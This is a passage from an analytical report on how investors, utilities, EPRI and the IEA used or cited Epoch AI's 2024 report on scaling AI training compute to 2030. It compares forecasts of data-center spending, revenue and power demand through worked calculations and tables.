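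Other forecasters are less worried. McKinsey's *Powering AI* calls an excess of data centers unlikely and cites a survey in which about a third of respondents were scaling up AI and 39 percent reported a measurable effect on earnings. The survey shows that companies use AI, but not that they will pay enough to cover the cost of the buildings. Goldman Sachs' *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025) modeled the risk directly. In its main scenario, customers occupy about 93 percent of data-center capacity at the peak in 2026. If the economy slows or AI earns too little, occupancy falls to around 80 percent by the end of the decade, which would hurt the owners' profits but is much milder than the catastrophe Bain describes.

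Investment has already passed Bain's figure. Fortune reports a Moody's forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave will invest a total of about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. Some of this will go to things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. If the companies needed four dollars of revenue for each dollar invested, as Bain assumes, they would need more than $3 trillion in annual revenue to support their 2026 spending alone.

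## Data-center and venture investors

Banks and consultancies advise on AI investment, but venture firms and data-center owners risk their own and their clients' money. The August 2024 report has only a short chapter and an appendix on whether investors would recover that money. *AI Infrastructure* (2026), a paper by the venture firm Activant Capital, cites the report directly for a figure about chips but uses other sources for its evidence on returns.

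### What the cluster would cost and what could pay for it

Epoch AI based its $200 billion price for the headline run on a duration of three months. That would take about 30 million H100-equivalents, which would have cost $900 billion at 2024 prices. But Epoch AI expected each year's chips to be 44 percent faster and 10 percent more expensive than the last:

30 million × $30,000 = $900 billion

$900 billion × 1.1⁶ ÷ 1.44⁶ ≈ $180 billion, or roughly $200 billion

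Epoch AI used global wages to show that someone might pay for the hardware. Workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so a company that captured 1 percent of that by automating their work would take in $600 billion a year, three times the price of the hardware. Epoch AI thought that investments of trillions of dollars would be justified if AI could effectively substitute for human labor, a condition separate from the four limits on scaling. It also cited economic models in which replacing most or all workers makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast.

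Epoch AI also said that a model such as GPT-5 could persuade investors sooner by earning more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $13 billion in 2025, according to Activant Capital, and near $50 billion in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). With steady growth in between, OpenAI would have earned a little over $20 billion in GPT-5's first year, so it probably passed the mark, though some of that revenue came from its other models.

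### A quarter of consumption for ten years

In the appendix, Epoch AI calculated how much people should be willing to give up to have full automation in 20 years instead of 30. It imagined a typical person who consumes the same amount, c, every year until automation arrives in year T, and an unlimited amount afterward. Each year before automation counts as a loss of 1/c^γ, so the loss is larger when consumption is lower. Each year's loss also counts 2 percent less than that of the year before. After automation there is no loss. Epoch AI set γ to 1, which gives:

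Total loss = (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^T) ÷ c

Waiting 30 years at normal consumption (c = 1): 23.3

Waiting 20 years at reduced consumption: 17.3 ÷ c

The two losses are equal when c = 17.3 ÷ 23.3 ≈ 0.74

The person would be equally well off giving up 26 percent of consumption every year if automation came ten years sooner. Epoch AI estimated that this would amount to around $4.7 trillion a year in the United States, where annual consumption is about $18.75 trillion.

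Epoch AI admitted that its assumptions were aggressive. The assumption of unlimited consumption has little effect on the result, although it sounds like the most extreme. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the 26 percent figure.

| Changed assumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 26 percent |
| Automation raises consumption tenfold, not without limit | 24 percent |
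| Automation only doubles consumption | 15 percent |
| Future losses count 5 percent less each year | 17 percent |
| Future losses count 10 percent less each year | 7 percent |
| People mind cuts in consumption more (γ = 3) | 9 percent |
| The spending has a 50 percent chance of working | 15 percent |
| The spending has a 10 percent chance of working | 3 percent |

The chance of success matters most. Epoch AI assumed that the sacrifice would bring automation forward by ten years, but did not estimate how much computing this would take, or whether any amount would be enough. Even with a 10 percent chance of success, the formula would justify spending about $630 billion a year in the United States alone. That is not far below the $720 to $740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Because the formula justifies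 so much spending even at low odds, investors can't use it to decide how much to spend.

The calculation also counts benefits to everyone, while a company that builds the cluster earns only what its customers pay. Competition could push prices far below what automation is worth to those customers. The 26 percent figure is therefore a better argument for public spending on AI than for buying shares in AI companies.

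Epoch AI did not settle whether companies or governments would spend "upwards of tens of billions of dollars" on large training runs, although the cluster in its main scenario would cost hundreds of billions.

### Activant Capital and Contrary Research

Activant Capital tried to estimate the market for AI computing and determine whether the construction boom was a bubble. It claimed that the world needs 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for scaling to continue, citing the August 2024 report in an endnote. Activant correctly treated this as a world total, but left out the condition that one developer could get a fifth of it. If that developer's share were smaller, the world would need more chips.

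Activant then added its own estimate that the factories needed to make another 30 to 40 million units a year would cost chip makers a total of $55 to $70 billion, or 1.5 to 2 times what TSMC invests annually. It concluded that chip production was unlikely to stop scaling.

Like Epoch AI, Activant considered power the tightest limit, but it did not cite the report for this. Its evidence included a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company had more chips than it could power, and waiting times for grid connections from a paper by Brookfield, which owns data centers and power plants. Activant expected data centers to need 30 GW of new generation a year, of which gas could supply more than 20 GW.

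Activant was much more confident than Epoch AI about the supply of training data and said there was "no data wall". It estimated that YouTube alone might hold 10 quadrillion tokens, based on the same 14 billion videos that Epoch AI had counted. Its estimate was higher because it assumed that each second of video would provide 1,024 tokens of training data, while Epoch AI's central guess was 22 and its highest was 290.

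Activant called the build-out rational and predicted a market of about $450 billion for AI cloud computing. Epoch AI's report supports only one premise of this business case, that enough chips can be made. Activant also estimated that the largest technology companies already earned more than 10 percent on their AI investment. This estimate depends on an assumed 40 percent operating margin on the extra revenue from AI.

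Burch (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Economics of the AI Build-Out*, written for Contrary Research, part of the investment firm Contrary. She credits "Epoch AI" for three charts on the price of running models, the size of training datasets and the cost of training. Her text doesn't name the 2024 report, and the charts could come from Epoch AI's other work, so they don't count as a direct citation.

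Burch argues that AI companies charge too little to recover their costs. The price of a token is falling, but customers keep moving to newer models and giving them longer tasks. Some users on a $200 subscription consumed up to $35,000 worth of tokens a month. She calls the economics of the build-out "fundamentally unstable" and says power is its real bottleneck. Contrary has a financial interest in the claim about power because it invests in Valar Atomics, which develops nuclear reactors.

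Papers from two venture firms are not enough to show how investors in general received Epoch's report. They do not show whether BOND drew on it for its 2025 report on AI trends, or whether Brookfield, Blackstone, KKR and DigitalBridge drew on it for their papers on data centers.

### When the money might run out

Activant concluded that AI could keep scaling at the forecast pace if someone was willing to pay for it. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, that by about 2029 no one would be willing to pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. He used Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly chips improve per dollar but did not cite the 2024 report.

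Nesov started with the systems that train the largest models. Their computing speed was growing 3.55-fold a year, but a dollar bought only about 1.4 times as much speed each year, so developers had to spend 2.35 times as much on each year's leading system as on the previous year's. The final column assumes training runs of three and a half months with 16-bit numbers.

| Year | Leading training system | Cost | Largest training run |
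|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (for GPT-4) | – | 2e25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4 to $5 billion | 3e26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 to $28 billion | 4e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | On trend | $140 billion | 5e28 FLOP |
| 2030 | On trend | $770 billion | – |

Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach without much more capable AI. Once budgets stop growing, training systems improve only as fast as chips get cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years. Developers would run short of text at about the same time. Nesov calculated that a sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for the indexed web.

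This limit is less of a threat to the report's headline than it first appears. The report assumed 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's speed, and allowed longer runs. On those terms, Nesov's system for 2028 could complete the headline run in six months:

1.5e22 × 2 × 40% × 16 million seconds ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

Nesov's argument is therefore compatible with a training run of about 2e29 FLOP happening two years early. Nesov mainly disputes the expectation that training runs will keep growing at the same pace afterward.

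Some readers thought Nesov had overestimated the slowdown. One commenter pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink, which could make data centers 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three years. Another commenter, estimating from chip production instead of budgets, expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown.

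In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean (2025) sketched a similar outcome without mentioning Epoch AI, although Dean is listed in the 2024 report's acknowledgments. In one of their two scenarios, growth in AI investment collapses around 2029 and later settles at 5 percent a year. In the other, automation makes the economy grow so fast that investment accelerates. They estimate that chips make up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's cost and lose their value within three years, so developers need new money every few years to maintain their existing capacity.

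### Revenue and spending in late 2026

So far, the largest sites are ahead of Nesov's projection. He projected a 2026 system as fast as about 1.1 million H100s, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. That is twice what Nesov expected a leading system to cost in 2028, although the chips would also serve customers and SpaceX may not carry out the plan.

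Revenue has grown quickly too. Patel and Dean expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In August 2025, Burch wrote that no leading AI company that rented its data centers was profitable. Anthropic has since told investors that it made an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs, on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

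These figures give a rough idea of how much revenue Nesov's systems would need. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in that quarter. If a developer kept that ratio and replaced its chips every three years, as Patel and Dean assume, it would need:

For the $140 billion system: $140 billion ÷ 3 × 1.7 ≈ $80 billion a year

For the $770 billion system: $770 billion ÷ 3 × 1.7 ≈ $440 billion a year

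Anthropic's current revenue could pay for the $140 billion system, but only if the company spent its whole computing budget on it. The $770 billion system would take more than five times that revenue, or almost three times if the chips lasted six years. Anthropic's target for 2028 is $190 to $200 billion. The $140 billion system therefore looks easier to pay for than it did when Nesov wrote, but the $770 billion one still depends on AI revenue growing far beyond its current level.

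Anthropic has already committed to much of this growth. EconoTimes reports that it has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, and at the same ratio Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $185 billion. But its quarterly growth has slowed to 45 percent, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its latest filing that growth may slow sharply. If Anthropic misses its target, the cloud companies that built data centers for it will also lose income.

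Those companies now invest more cash than their operations bring in. In January 2026, Activant could still say the build-out was paid for from positive free cash flow, the cash left after investment. From January to September, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle invested $556.9 billion, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The last time their investment exceeded their operating cash was in 2011. The gap widened to $31.8 billion in the latest quarter alone, when only Microsoft covered its investment from operations, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

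The companies can borrow the difference for some time. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Meta plans to raise another $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so chip makers are helping a customer finance its purchases. But shareholders are growing impatient. In a November survey by Bank of America that PYMNTS cites, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in investment within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to invest more. The businesses buying AI were more committed. None of the 180 technology executives that PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to reduce their AI budget.

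Even without a cut, spending may grow more slowly. Investment by the four largest companies was 84 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Bank of America expects spending of at most $1,163 billion in 2027, roughly one and a half times this year's total. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, the computing power that companies buy each year would grow about 2.1-fold, well below the 3.55-fold growth of Nesov's training systems.

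Developers could still keep up that pace for a while by increasing their biggest training run's share of the world's chips 1.7-fold each year. In a little over four years, that share would grow from 2.5 percent, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, to the 26 percent that the 2024 report allowed. But this would leave a smaller share for serving customers, whose payments are supposed to fund the next system.

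## Utilities and the joint study with EPRI

Epoch AI's 2024 report used a scenario from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), in which data-center demand grows 15 percent a year, as one input to its power limit. A year later, EPRI hired Epoch AI to forecast how much power AI would need. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW and that American AI data centers will need more than 50 GW in total. The 2024 report's figures were 6 GW and 30 GW.

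### An institute that utilities pay for

EPRI is a nonprofit founded in 1972. Hundreds of organizations, mostly electric utilities, fund it, and its members collect about 90 percent of American utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*. Utilities that pay each year to take part in its programs advise on the research and get the results at no extra cost, according to EPRI's *Distribution Area Quick Reference*.

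Utilities need forecasts because they have to commit to new equipment long before customers use it. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), developers can often build a data center much faster than a utility can expand the grid to serve it. A utility also sees only the requests for power in its own territory, and developers have made some of the same requests elsewhere. A national forecast gives the utility something to compare those requests with.

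EPRI published the 15 percent scenario in May 2024. In it, data centers would use up to 9.1 percent of American electricity by 2030, compared with about 4 percent at the time.

### Three growth rates

Josh You, who co-wrote the 2024 report, led the joint study with David Owen, another Epoch AI researcher. The study is therefore better evidence that EPRI valued Epoch AI's work than that EPRI independently reached the same conclusions.

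The method starts with the growth of training compute and divides it by two things that reduce the power a run needs:

Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

With rounded historical rates, this gives 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.3, so power would more than double each year. For 2025 to 2030, the authors estimated each rate separately.

Epoch AI and EPRI assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, as it had since 2018, with a 90 percent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Chip efficiency had improved by 26 percent a year across a set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and by 40 percent a year across nine widely used AI chips. They used the average, 33 percent, as the low scenario. The high scenario, 52 percent, adds the doubling in efficiency that a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could bring, spread over five years.

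The authors expected training runs to lengthen more slowly than before. Runs had been getting 26 percent longer each year among notable models, and about 50 percent longer among the largest. Many now lasted around 100 days, and another six years of 26 percent growth would bring them to 400. Earlier research had put the useful limit at 14 or 15 months, beyond which a run would lose out to one that started later, and competition gives developers reason to stop well short of that. The authors therefore assumed growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 15 percent, runs would last about 200 days in 2030.

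A simulation drew the three rates at random from these ranges. Its middle result was growth of 2.6 times a year, with 2.2 and 2.9 as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The starting point was a trend line through the largest models, which stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025:

Low: 80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4 GW

Middle: 80 MW × 2.57⁵ ≈ 9 GW

High: 80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16 GW

The study doesn't give the middle figure. It also mentions a baseline of around 100 MW, but that would give 5 to 21 GW, so the published range must come from the 80 MW baseline. The largest actual training run, for xAI's Grok 3, needed about 150 MW. Starting from that figure would give 8 to 31 GW, though a single record is a less reliable baseline than a trend.

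Epoch AI and EPRI checked the forecast against past growth in power. The power used to train the models with the most compute had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018, and the power used by leading AI supercomputers had grown 1.95-fold a year. Both rates are at or below the bottom of the forecast range, so the forecast requires power to grow faster than it has.

This acceleration depends on how developers respond once they can't extend training runs much further. The forecast assumes that they will buy more chips to keep compute on trend, but the authors acknowledge that developers might accept slower growth in compute instead. If power kept growing 2.2-fold a year and the other two rates took their middle values, compute would grow by 2.2 × 1.42 × 1.15 ≈ 3.6 times a year. The largest run of 2030 would then be a little under half the size that the 4.2-fold trend implies.

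### Why 6 GW became 4 to 16

| | August 2024 report | Joint study, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27 MW in 2024 | About 80 MW in early 2025 |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4.1-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Yearly gain in efficiency, including 8-bit numbers | About 44 percent | 33 to 52 percent |
| Yearly growth in run length | 20 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
| Yearly growth in power | About 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold |
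| Largest run in 2030 | 6 GW | 4 to 16 GW |
| US capacity for AI in 2030 | 30 GW | More than 50 GW |

Epoch AI hardly changed its view of chips. The 44 percent in the table combines the 2024 report's 28 percent annual improvement with its doubling from 8-bit numbers, which is close to the middle of the newer range. Run length explains more of the difference. If the joint study had kept the 2024 report's 20 percent for run length, its middle estimate would be about 7 GW instead of 9. Most of the remaining gap comes from the starting point, since the 2024 path would have reached only about 65 MW in 2025.

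The 2024 report compared its figure of 8 GW with what one developer could obtain, but the joint study makes no such comparison. Epoch AI wrote in its summary that the study did not model supply limits in detail, and that so much growth was not certain to be feasible, especially at the upper end.

### From 5 GW to more than 50

The two estimates of American AI capacity measure different things. The 2024 report's 30 GW was the power supply left for AI after subtracting what other computing would use. For the joint study, Epoch AI estimated how much power AI would need if chip sales or investment kept growing. Epoch AI assumed that AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of 10 GW in 2025, half of it in the United States.

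| Basis of the projection | Assumed yearly growth | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64 percent | 60 GW |
| Chip production, from the 2024 report | 70 percent | 70 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment at its 2025 pace | 40 percent | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of AI investment | 5 percent | 30 GW |

The third row is uncertain. At the growth rate given in the study, 40 percent a year, the United States would have only 27 GW of capacity in 2030, but the yearly additions described in a footnote would bring it to about 80 GW. The American share is also a rough assumption. According to evidence cited in the study, the country accounted for 45 percent of the energy use of all data centers but 75 percent of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers.

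The authors then compared the 50 GW with forecasts for all data centers, including the 2024 report's projection that total American capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW. That increase is also 50 GW, but the 2024 report had assigned nearly half of it to computing other than AI. If AI reached 50 GW and other uses took the 60 GW that Epoch AI had expected, the total would be 110 GW, which requires growth of 18 percent a year instead of 15.

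The same table lists EPRI's own 15 percent scenario as a separate forecast, but the two rows are not fully independent because EPRI had a part in both. Epoch AI called its use of 15 percent "arguably conservative" in 2024, while the joint study lists the same rate among "aggressive scenarios."

By the 2024 method, the larger total of 50 GW would provide about 13 GW for a single training run. That is about one and a half times the middle estimate of 9 GW, a slightly wider margin than in the 2024 report. But this calculation counts projected demand as existing supply.

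So far, AI capacity has grown faster than in any row of the table. Even at 70 percent a year, global capacity would have gone from 10 GW to 17 GW by the beginning of 2026, but Epoch AI has since estimated about 30 GW for the end of 2025. Some of the gap may come from a low starting figure or from different ways of counting a data center's overhead.

### How the study cites the 2024 report

The joint study cites the 2024 report in a footnote and in both of its tables of growth forecasts. The footnote credits the report with finding that fourfold annual growth in compute was feasible through 2030, and adds that the constraints might become binding shortly afterward. It lists chips, power and data as constraints but omits latency. Elsewhere, the study links to the report's passages on images and video as training data and on distributed training. Epoch AI's summary of the study also cites the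 report for the claim that growth could continue and would require "over 5 GW."

These are the clearest citations of the report in anything published for the power industry, but Epoch AI was citing itself. They show how the report reached utilities under EPRI's name, so a utility executive who never read it could still have seen its growth rates for chips and data centers.

### What power companies heard

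EPRI released the study on 11 August 2025, the first day of its Summer Seminar in Coronado, California. The heads of Constellation, PPL, Pacific Gas & Electric and other power companies spoke at the event. EPRI (2025) opened its press release with the forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, but did not mention the upper end of 16 GW.

EPRI's chief executive, Arshad Mansoor, recommended a "build-to-balance approach," in which power companies build new infrastructure while data centers adjust their demand to help the grid. A data center that can cut its load during the few hours when the grid is most strained may get connected sooner and need less new equipment. EPRI had founded an initiative called DCFlex to test this kind of flexibility, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and several utilities among its first members. In its field experiments, AI data centers reduced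 their computing clusters' power use by 10 to 20 percent during periods of peak demand. The same reduction for a 9 GW training run would be 0.9 to 1.8 GW.

The study quotes a US Department of Energy report that considers serving users more flexible than training, because a company can send individual requests to wherever power is available.

EPRI's other suggestion was distributed training. Google had reportedly linked training sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Linking sites can relieve an overloaded connection at one of them, but sites this close may still depend on the same utility. To relieve that utility, a developer would have to spread the run over a wider area, and the utility would lose some of the new sales it had planned for.

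The trade press covered the study quickly, and outlets differed mainly in how much they took from the study itself:

- In S&P Global, Huq gave the full range of 4 to 16 GW and reported EPRI's doubts about whether suppliers could meet the demand. The article treated Meta's and OpenAI's plans for large sites as EPRI's own forecasts, although the study had only listed them.
- Modern Power Systems followed the press release closely, with "more than 4 GW" and none of the study's reservations about supply.
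- Behr (2025), in *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants*, compared the 50 GW with more than half the capacity of all American nuclear plants, and made the forecast conditional on continued exponential growth.
- RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the expected growth in its subheading as "Sharp but not Unlimited."

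The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, also passed on the main findings in the words of the press release.

The largest error appeared in EPRI's own magazine, *EPRI Journal*. Its 2025 article *When Knowledge Demands Power* reported that the power needed to train models had "more than doubled over the past decade." The study found that it had more than doubled every year, which is more than a thousandfold increase over ten years. Utility staff who relied on the article, an account of the Summer Seminar, would have badly underestimated the trend.

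### What utilities plan with

The searches on EPRI and its study did not cover utilities' resource plans, rate cases, investor presentations or regulatory filings, so it is an open question whether utilities cite Epoch AI in them.

EPRI's later work suggests that the joint study had a limited role in its planning advice. In February 2026, EPRI published new scenarios for data centers, built from a list of projects. The low scenario counts most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario counts all sites in both groups, plus 30 percent of those in early planning. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues expect data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, about 60 percent more than EPRI had projected in 2024. Their brief compares this with a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast based on chip shipments,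 and does not mention Epoch AI. EPRI still includes the joint study among its public analyses (Wilson 2026, *Powering Data Centers*).

A utility can't tell from a forecast that the largest training run will need 9 GW whether it will have to supply any of that power. A list of projects is more useful because it gives locations. Blanford and colleagues expect data centers to use 39 to 57 percent of Virginia's electricity in 2030, while other states will have few of them.

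### Who pays if the data center does not come

State commissions normally approve rates that cover the cost of a utility's plants and power lines, plus a return for its investors. New demand therefore gives a utility a reason to invest and a way to increase its profits. American electricity use grew by only 0.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, and EPRI now expects it to grow by 2 to 3.6 percent a year. A utility can easily use the joint study's forecast as a business case for new investment.

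EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) explains that new demand lowers the average price for all customers if the extra cost per kilowatt-hour is below the utility's average, and raises it if the extra cost is above. It cites the joint study only for the growth of data centers.

Suppose a utility sells 60 TWh a year at an average cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a data center adds 7 TWh. The average falls to 9.8 cents if the new supply costs 8 cents, and rises to 10.3 cents if it costs 13. If the utility builds plants that cost $400 million a year and the data center never opens, existing customers would pay about 10.7 cents and get nothing for the increase. Economists call such an investment a stranded cost.

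Recent experience with electricity prices is fairly encouraging. EPRI cites a study of American states from 2019 to 2024 in which a 10 percent increase in electricity use was associated with a price reduction of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. But large customers tend to choose places where power is cheap, so the growth may not have caused the lower prices. The relationship was also weaker for households, and the study covers a period when more utilities had spare capacity, before most of the gigawatt-scale sites opened.

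Utilities and regulators have begun to shift the risk to the data centers:

| Where | Which customers | Contract | Main protection for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, state commission's rules | New customers above 100 MW | Up to 15 years | Minimum bills, and payment for grid work as it proceeds |
| Louisiana, Entergy | Meta, with 2.26 GW of new gas plants | 15 years | Meta guarantees the plants' full annual revenue |
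| Wisconsin, We Energies (proposed) | Customers of 500 MW or more | 10 years at first | A customer who leaves pays what the utility has yet to recover |
| Indiana, NIPSCO | Amazon, 2.4 GW by 2032 | 15 years | A separate affiliate invests $7 billion in plants and storage |

Meta's Louisiana campus is also one of the planned sites that the joint study lists in support of its forecast.

Most of these contracts are shorter than the life of the equipment. EPRI notes that plants and transmission lines can last 30 to 50 years. If a utility recovers their cost evenly over that time, 50 to 70 percent remains unpaid after 15 years. For an investment the size of NIPSCO's, that would be $3.5 to $4.9 billion. Utilities can avoid this by recovering the whole cost within the contract, as EPRI suggests, but the data center then pays more each year. The Wisconsin proposal deals with the problem most directly,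 by requiring a departing customer to pay the remainder.

Better chips are another risk for utilities. In the joint study's formula, the largest training run needs about half as much power after five years if efficiency improves by 52 percent a year rather than 33 percent. A utility that had built for the lower rate could have twice the capacity its customer wanted. Epoch AI and EPRI thought developers might use the savings for larger runs instead of reducing their power use. They also expected companies to keep expensive chips busy with other work after a training run ended, so demand at an existing site should be fairly steady.

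The study's forecast ends in 2030, and the study states that fourfold growth in compute would almost certainly have to slow by the 2030s. However, a gas plant that opens in 2030 may need paying customers until 2060.

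## Energy agencies and grid planners

Epoch AI asked how much power one developer could obtain for a single training run, while energy agencies and grid planners ask how much electricity all data centers will need, and where and when they will need it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, cites four of Epoch AI's datasets in its main study of the subject, but not the August 2024 report. The IEA's forecast for American data centers is still close to the capacity Epoch AI assumed.

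### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

Epoch AI gave its results in gigawatts, which measure how fast a data center uses electricity at a given moment. Energy agencies usually forecast terawatt-hours (TWh), the total over a year. IEA's *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, puts the electricity use of the world's data centers at about 415 TWh in 2024 and 945 TWh in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power:

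945 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 108 GW

Data centers need much more capacity than this average. The IEA expects them to have 226 GW of equipment in 2030 and to run it at 48 percent of capacity. Many servers are idle part of the time, and even the most efficient operators use only about half their computing capacity.

The headline training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 6 GW for about seven months, or 5,100 hours. At the load factor of 84 percent that the IEA assumes for training, it would use:

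6 GW × 5,100 hours × 84% ≈ 26 TWh

This is less than 3 percent of the forecast for 2030. The IEA's total would hardly change if the run never took place, so the agency has little need for an estimate of how large a run could get.

The same run would matter a great deal to the utilities that supplied its power. Data centers use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but 25 percent of Virginia's and around 20 percent of Ireland's. The IEA expects them to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand by 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States. Half of the American data centers under development are in existing large clusters, where the grid is most likely to be short of capacity.

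AI also makes a data center's demand less steady. According to the IEA, an AI data center's server load can repeatedly swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. On a 1 GW campus, the swing could approach half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The IEA expects data centers to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth out such swings. Neither annual electricity use in terawatt-hours nor Epoch AI's estimate of how many gigawatts a developer could get measures these swings.

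### How the IEA arrives at 945 TWh

The IEA uses a method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that starts with the number of servers companies will buy:

1. The market research firm IDC forecasts server shipments to 2028, taking account of supply constraints, and the IEA extends the trend to 2030.
2. New servers join those already in use, and old ones retire. The total grows by more than 60 percent, about a third of it because operators keep their servers longer.
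3. The IEA multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws, with an allowance for idle time.
4. It adds storage and network equipment, which brings the total for computing hardware to 733 TWh.
5. It multiplies this by the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computing hardware. The ratio covers cooling and other overhead.

733 TWh × 1.29 ≈ 945 TWh

The ratio was 1.41 in 2024. Without the expected improvement in cooling, the forecast would be about 90 TWh higher.

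In the IEA's projection, accelerated servers, which contain AI chips or similar processors, make up less than a tenth of servers in 2030 but account for almost half of the growth in electricity use. A server with eight such chips can draw more than 10 kilowatts, while one with two draws less than 2 kilowatts. The IEA expects the electricity use of accelerated servers to grow by 30 percent a year and that of conventional servers by 9 percent. Epoch AI had assumed 8 percent annual growth for computing other than AI.

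The forecast is therefore not purely one of demand, because companies can only buy the servers that manufacturers are able to make. The IEA also modeled three alternatives to its main forecast, which it calls the Base Case:

| Case | Main assumption | Electricity use in 2030 | Average power | Installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer local constraints | 1,264 TWh | 144 GW | 305 GW |
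| Base | Industry forecasts for server shipments | 945 TWh | 108 GW | 226 GW |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, better hardware and software | 792 TWh | 90 GW | 185 GW |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, more bottlenecks | 669 TWh | 76 GW | 158 GW |

The highest figure is almost twice the lowest, for a year that was less than six years away when the IEA published them.

### What the IEA takes from Epoch AI

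The IEA cites all four Epoch AI datasets in its opening chapter, which explains what AI is and how it uses energy, but none in the chapter that forecasts demand. It used one dataset to compare AI systems with people on standard tests and another to compare the efficiency of chips. It used the other two, which list AI models and the computation they required, to estimate how much electricity training uses.

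To estimate GPT-4's power draw, the IEA started with 25,000 chips rated at about 10 MW in total, roughly doubled that to include the rest of the servers, and added 9 percent for cooling and other overhead, which gave 22 MW. Over 14 weeks of training at 84 percent load, GPT-4 would have used about 42 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The largest run in the data used around 310 GWh, and the headline run of 2e29 FLOP would use more than 80 times that.

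The IEA repeated the calculation for the models with enough data, then used the results to estimate the rest from their training compute. It assumed the average for models whose compute was also unknown. The total for 283 large models since 2020 came to about 1.7 TWh, or 0.1 percent of what data centers used in those years.

This is not the share of data-center electricity that goes to developing AI. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, a summary of the joint study with EPRI, divides AI's power demand roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users. Accelerated servers used 15 percent of data-center electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh. A third of that would be 21 TWh in a single year, more than ten times the IEA's total for five years of training. Some of those servers do scientific computing, and developers also train many smaller models and some they never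 release, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The IEA describes its estimate as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The IEA used Epoch AI's data on models and chips, and reached its own view of the power supply. It cited Epoch AI work other than the 2024 report, so the citation is not evidence of whether its analysts found that report convincing.

### American forecasts

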